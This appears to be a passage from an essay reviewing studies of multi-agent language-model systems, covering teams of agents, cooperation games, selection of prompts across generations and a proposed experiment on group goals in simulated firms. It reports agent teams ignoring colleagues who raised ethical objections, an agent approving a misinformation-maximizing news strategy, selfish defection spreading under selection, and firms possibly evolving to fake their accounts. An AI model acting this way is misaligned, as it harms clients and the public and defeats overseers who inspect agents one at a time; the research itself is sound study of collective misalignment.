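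With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, ethics meant keeping to principles that Anthropic had published for its models, and teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap was due to single agents refusing more jobs, since a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did what the client wanted, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' work less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

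The transcripts suggest that the teams' behavior came from how they divided work and handled objections, rather than from the teams acquiring a goal, profit, that their members lacked. Managers divided each job into small tasks and left the ethical limits out of the task descriptions. Agents who could see the whole job raised concerns, while agents who only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Colleagues ignored the emails that raised concerns, then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. On the news project, one agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy without comment.

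This looks like lost responsibility. The profit goal came from the client's brief, and the team lost track of everything else. Only the treatment of objectors resembles a group goal. The team kept working towards the proposal after some members had dropped out, much as an agent works around an obstacle. But each agent may only have been avoiding colleagues who didn't help with its own task.

Swapping the two aims would help decide between the explanations. Suppose the client asked the sepsis team to miss as few cases as possible and mentioned the budget only once, near the end of the brief. If the team has a profit goal of its own, it should still look for savings, but if it neglects any aim its task descriptions omit, it should overspend. Shen and colleagues didn't run this test, so the evidence for lost responsibility is good but incomplete.

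The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap for consulting shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the teams' business advantage also disappeared. The gap for sepsis nearly disappeared, while the gap for news recommendations stayed the same. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. One had low ethics scores even when working alone, and the other struggled to send emails in the right format.

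Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, and found that the structure made little difference. They didn't let the successful ones multiply, so the experiment can't reveal a group adaptation. It does show that someone who inspects each agent separately can miss a danger, even if the group has no goal of its own.

Group size may matter more in other settings. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between language models can strengthen their individual biases, create new ones or reverse them, depending on how many agents take part. A reversed preference isn't enough to show that a group has a goal, even though it might make the group look like an agent with its own opinion. Drivers, for example, can create a traffic jam that none of them wants.

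### Rival teams

In the Paris experiment, people contributed more to their pair when it competed with another pair. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) looks for a similar effect in AI agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

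Tonini and Galke ran tournaments between six copies of one small model and measured how often the agents cooperated. In one version, there were no teams and every agent played every other agent. In another, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only their rivals. In the last, they played both teammates and rivals. Each version was run five times per model.

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
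|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito didn't fit this pattern, and it did worst on questions about how the game worked.

The instructions may explain most of this. Agents without teams were told to seek the highest personal score, while agents in teams were told to seek a high score for their group. Two teammates who both cooperate earn 6 points for the team, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that follows the instruction should therefore cooperate with teammates and, at least in a single round, defect against rivals. In the combined version, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. Perfectly obedient agents would cooperate only in those matches, giving a cooperation rate of 40% if all matches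 were equally long, which is close to Phi-4's rate.

Both models also cooperated more in the opening round of the combined version than in that of the others, even though they didn't yet know who their opponent was. Phi-4 cooperated 43% of the time in the combined version and 29% in the others. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent had a fair chance of helping the team.

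Tonini and Galke gave each individual agent its group's score as a goal. No group died out or founded another, so rivalry changed the agents' goals without any selection taking place.

Groups can also compete for members. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points for ten rounds. When one group was richer, members of the poorer group didn't move to it uninvited, even though moving was free. Many agents running on weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. If AI firms worked like this, they would stay distinct, but good practices would rarely spread through firms attracting agents from one another.

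### Selecting one agent at a time

Other researchers have added real selection, usually among individual agents. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a giving game for ten generations, in which the more successful half of the agents advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose with one model and fell with another. But their design couldn't rule out that newcomers tended to shift their strategies in a particular direction regardless of who advised them. In Price's equation, such a shift falls under the term for imperfect copying, not selection.

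Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a control for this. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts (standing instructions), did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

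When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of that of one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, they replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of random prompts, so prompts changed without selection. They ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fined wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
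| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| Control without selection | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the control could be due to chance. If it isn't, rewriting alone might account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined wrong answers. Without the control, we would probably have attributed the whole improvement to selection.

Accuracy collapsed in the other market, where wrong answers cost nothing. Agents that wrote less saved money, but with this model they also made more mistakes. The low accuracy is a side effect, like the better soil that earthworms leave behind. Someone who saw only the final agents, with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", might think that the population was trying to be useless, and could misread a firm in the same way.

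In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Prompts can therefore vary, be inherited and compete well enough to adapt within 25 rounds. But the agents never communicated or worked together, so Pilgrim and colleagues selected individual members of a population that was not an organization.

When agents do affect each other, selection among individuals can make all of them worse off. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants. Each user chose a model and told it to act selfishly or for the common good, and users tended to copy others who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

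Price's equation shows why group size matters. In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among the group. Suppose half the players always contribute, the rest never do, and groups form at random. In groups of four, the between-group part of selection on contributing is 0.063 and the within-group part is −0.188. In groups of 64, they are 0.004 and −0.246, because large random groups have similar shares of contributors. The actual strategies were more complicated, since agents could react to what others had done.

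Selfish strategies don't always displace cooperative ones. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a network, and successful strategies multiplied. Cooperation lasted over 100 generations, though its stability depended on the shape of the network.

### Winning at one table

An agent's competitors also matter. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in groups of six players, using every combination of two models. Each player started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability p.

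Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid its fair share, 2 units a round. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one Qwen player and five Gemini players all play this way, the pool reaches 118 and misses the target. Qwen has 22 units left and the others have 20 each, so with p at 0.9 their expected savings are 2.2 and 2.0. If Qwen had paid the last 2 units, everyone would have kept 20. Not paying them lowers Qwen's expected savings by 17.8 units but leaves it with slightly more than each of the other players.

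Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which models would take over if agents tended to copy whoever earned more. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups would then meet the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. At p = 0.5, the figures were 28% and 75%.

They then repeated the calculation for 30 agents who sat at random tables. Agents now also compared themselves with players at other tables, where paying the fair share had saved everyone's money. Gemini took over at both risk levels, and at p = 0.9 groups would meet the target in almost every game. A population of seven or eight agents was enough to change the winner. At p = 0.1, Qwen won in both the original population and the population of 30.

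A firm that used the top earner on each team as its template would be repeating the single-table version. Comparing agents across teams should do less damage, but the result isn't general, because the winner could change when selection was weak or one of the models was missing. Tables also broke up after each game, and Huynh and colleagues state that their calculation doesn't represent group reproduction.

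### Selecting groups

Some researchers have begun to apply selection to groups of AI agents. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues in which agents' prompts evolved. Selection among individuals led to widespread defection, while selection among groups kept the prompts prosocial. If the prompts stayed prosocial because groups with such prompts did better, then prosociality, like calmness in Muir's hens, is a group adaptation but not a group-level trait.

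*C-Evolve*, a method for improving AI systems, comes closer to selecting for how the members fit together. It evolves prompts in separate populations, combines prompts from different populations into groups, and has each group answer by majority vote. Suppose two prompts each get seven out of ten questions right. They both miss one question, and exactly one of them is right on four others, so a third prompt decides those four. If the third prompt gets eight of the ten right but misses two of the four, the group scores 7. A third prompt that gets only six right, including all four, raises the group's score to 9, so selection based on the group's vote favors it even though it is less accurate alone.

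This is deliberate breeding for complementary skills, and it could produce a group adaptation. But a group that answers questions by majority vote doesn't need a goal beyond the task its designers gave it.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies selects whole organizations over many generations and then tests whether they have acquired a goal as a group. Such an experiment could start with 30 simulated freight firms, each with five agents in different roles. All the agents would run on the same model, so firms would differ only in their files: role descriptions, shared notes and rules about who writes to whom. After each round of trading, the firms with the worst results would close, and the best would found new firms by copying all their files with a few random changes.

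The goal given to the firms has to differ from the one that selection favours. For example, every firm could be instructed to deliver on time, while its survival depends on how much cash it has left, and no agent knows about this rule. If firms ended up sacrificing punctuality for cash, their instructions couldn't explain it.

Three comparison groups would help identify the cause. In the first, firms would close and multiply at random, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' control. In the second, the researchers would select agents by individual results and assign them to new firms each round. In the third, no firm would close, but each firm's manager could redesign it after seeing its accounts. If the redesigned firms became just as well organized, selection between firms wouldn't be needed to explain the organization.

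After 50 generations, the researchers could swap agents, along with their role descriptions, between equally successful firms. If profits fell sharply, the firms' success must have depended on how their roles fitted together, which would be evidence of a group-level trait. To test for a goal, they could make the firms' usual way of saving cash expensive. A firm with a goal would find another way to save, perhaps within a single round, while a firm with only habits would carry on as before until selection removed it.

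They would also have to read every file and question every agent separately. If the manager's notes included an instruction to protect the cash, the goal might be only the manager's. The best evidence for a group goal would be that the firm kept finding new ways to protect its cash even though no agent was trying to do so, and that a model with a single decision-maker correctly predicted the firm's responses.

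With four versions and five repeats of each, the experiment would need 150,000 agent-rounds, ten times as many as Pilgrim and colleagues used. Each agent-round would also take far longer than an arithmetic problem. The accounts would have to be very hard to falsify, because otherwise 50 generations of selection might mostly produce firms that are good at faking them.
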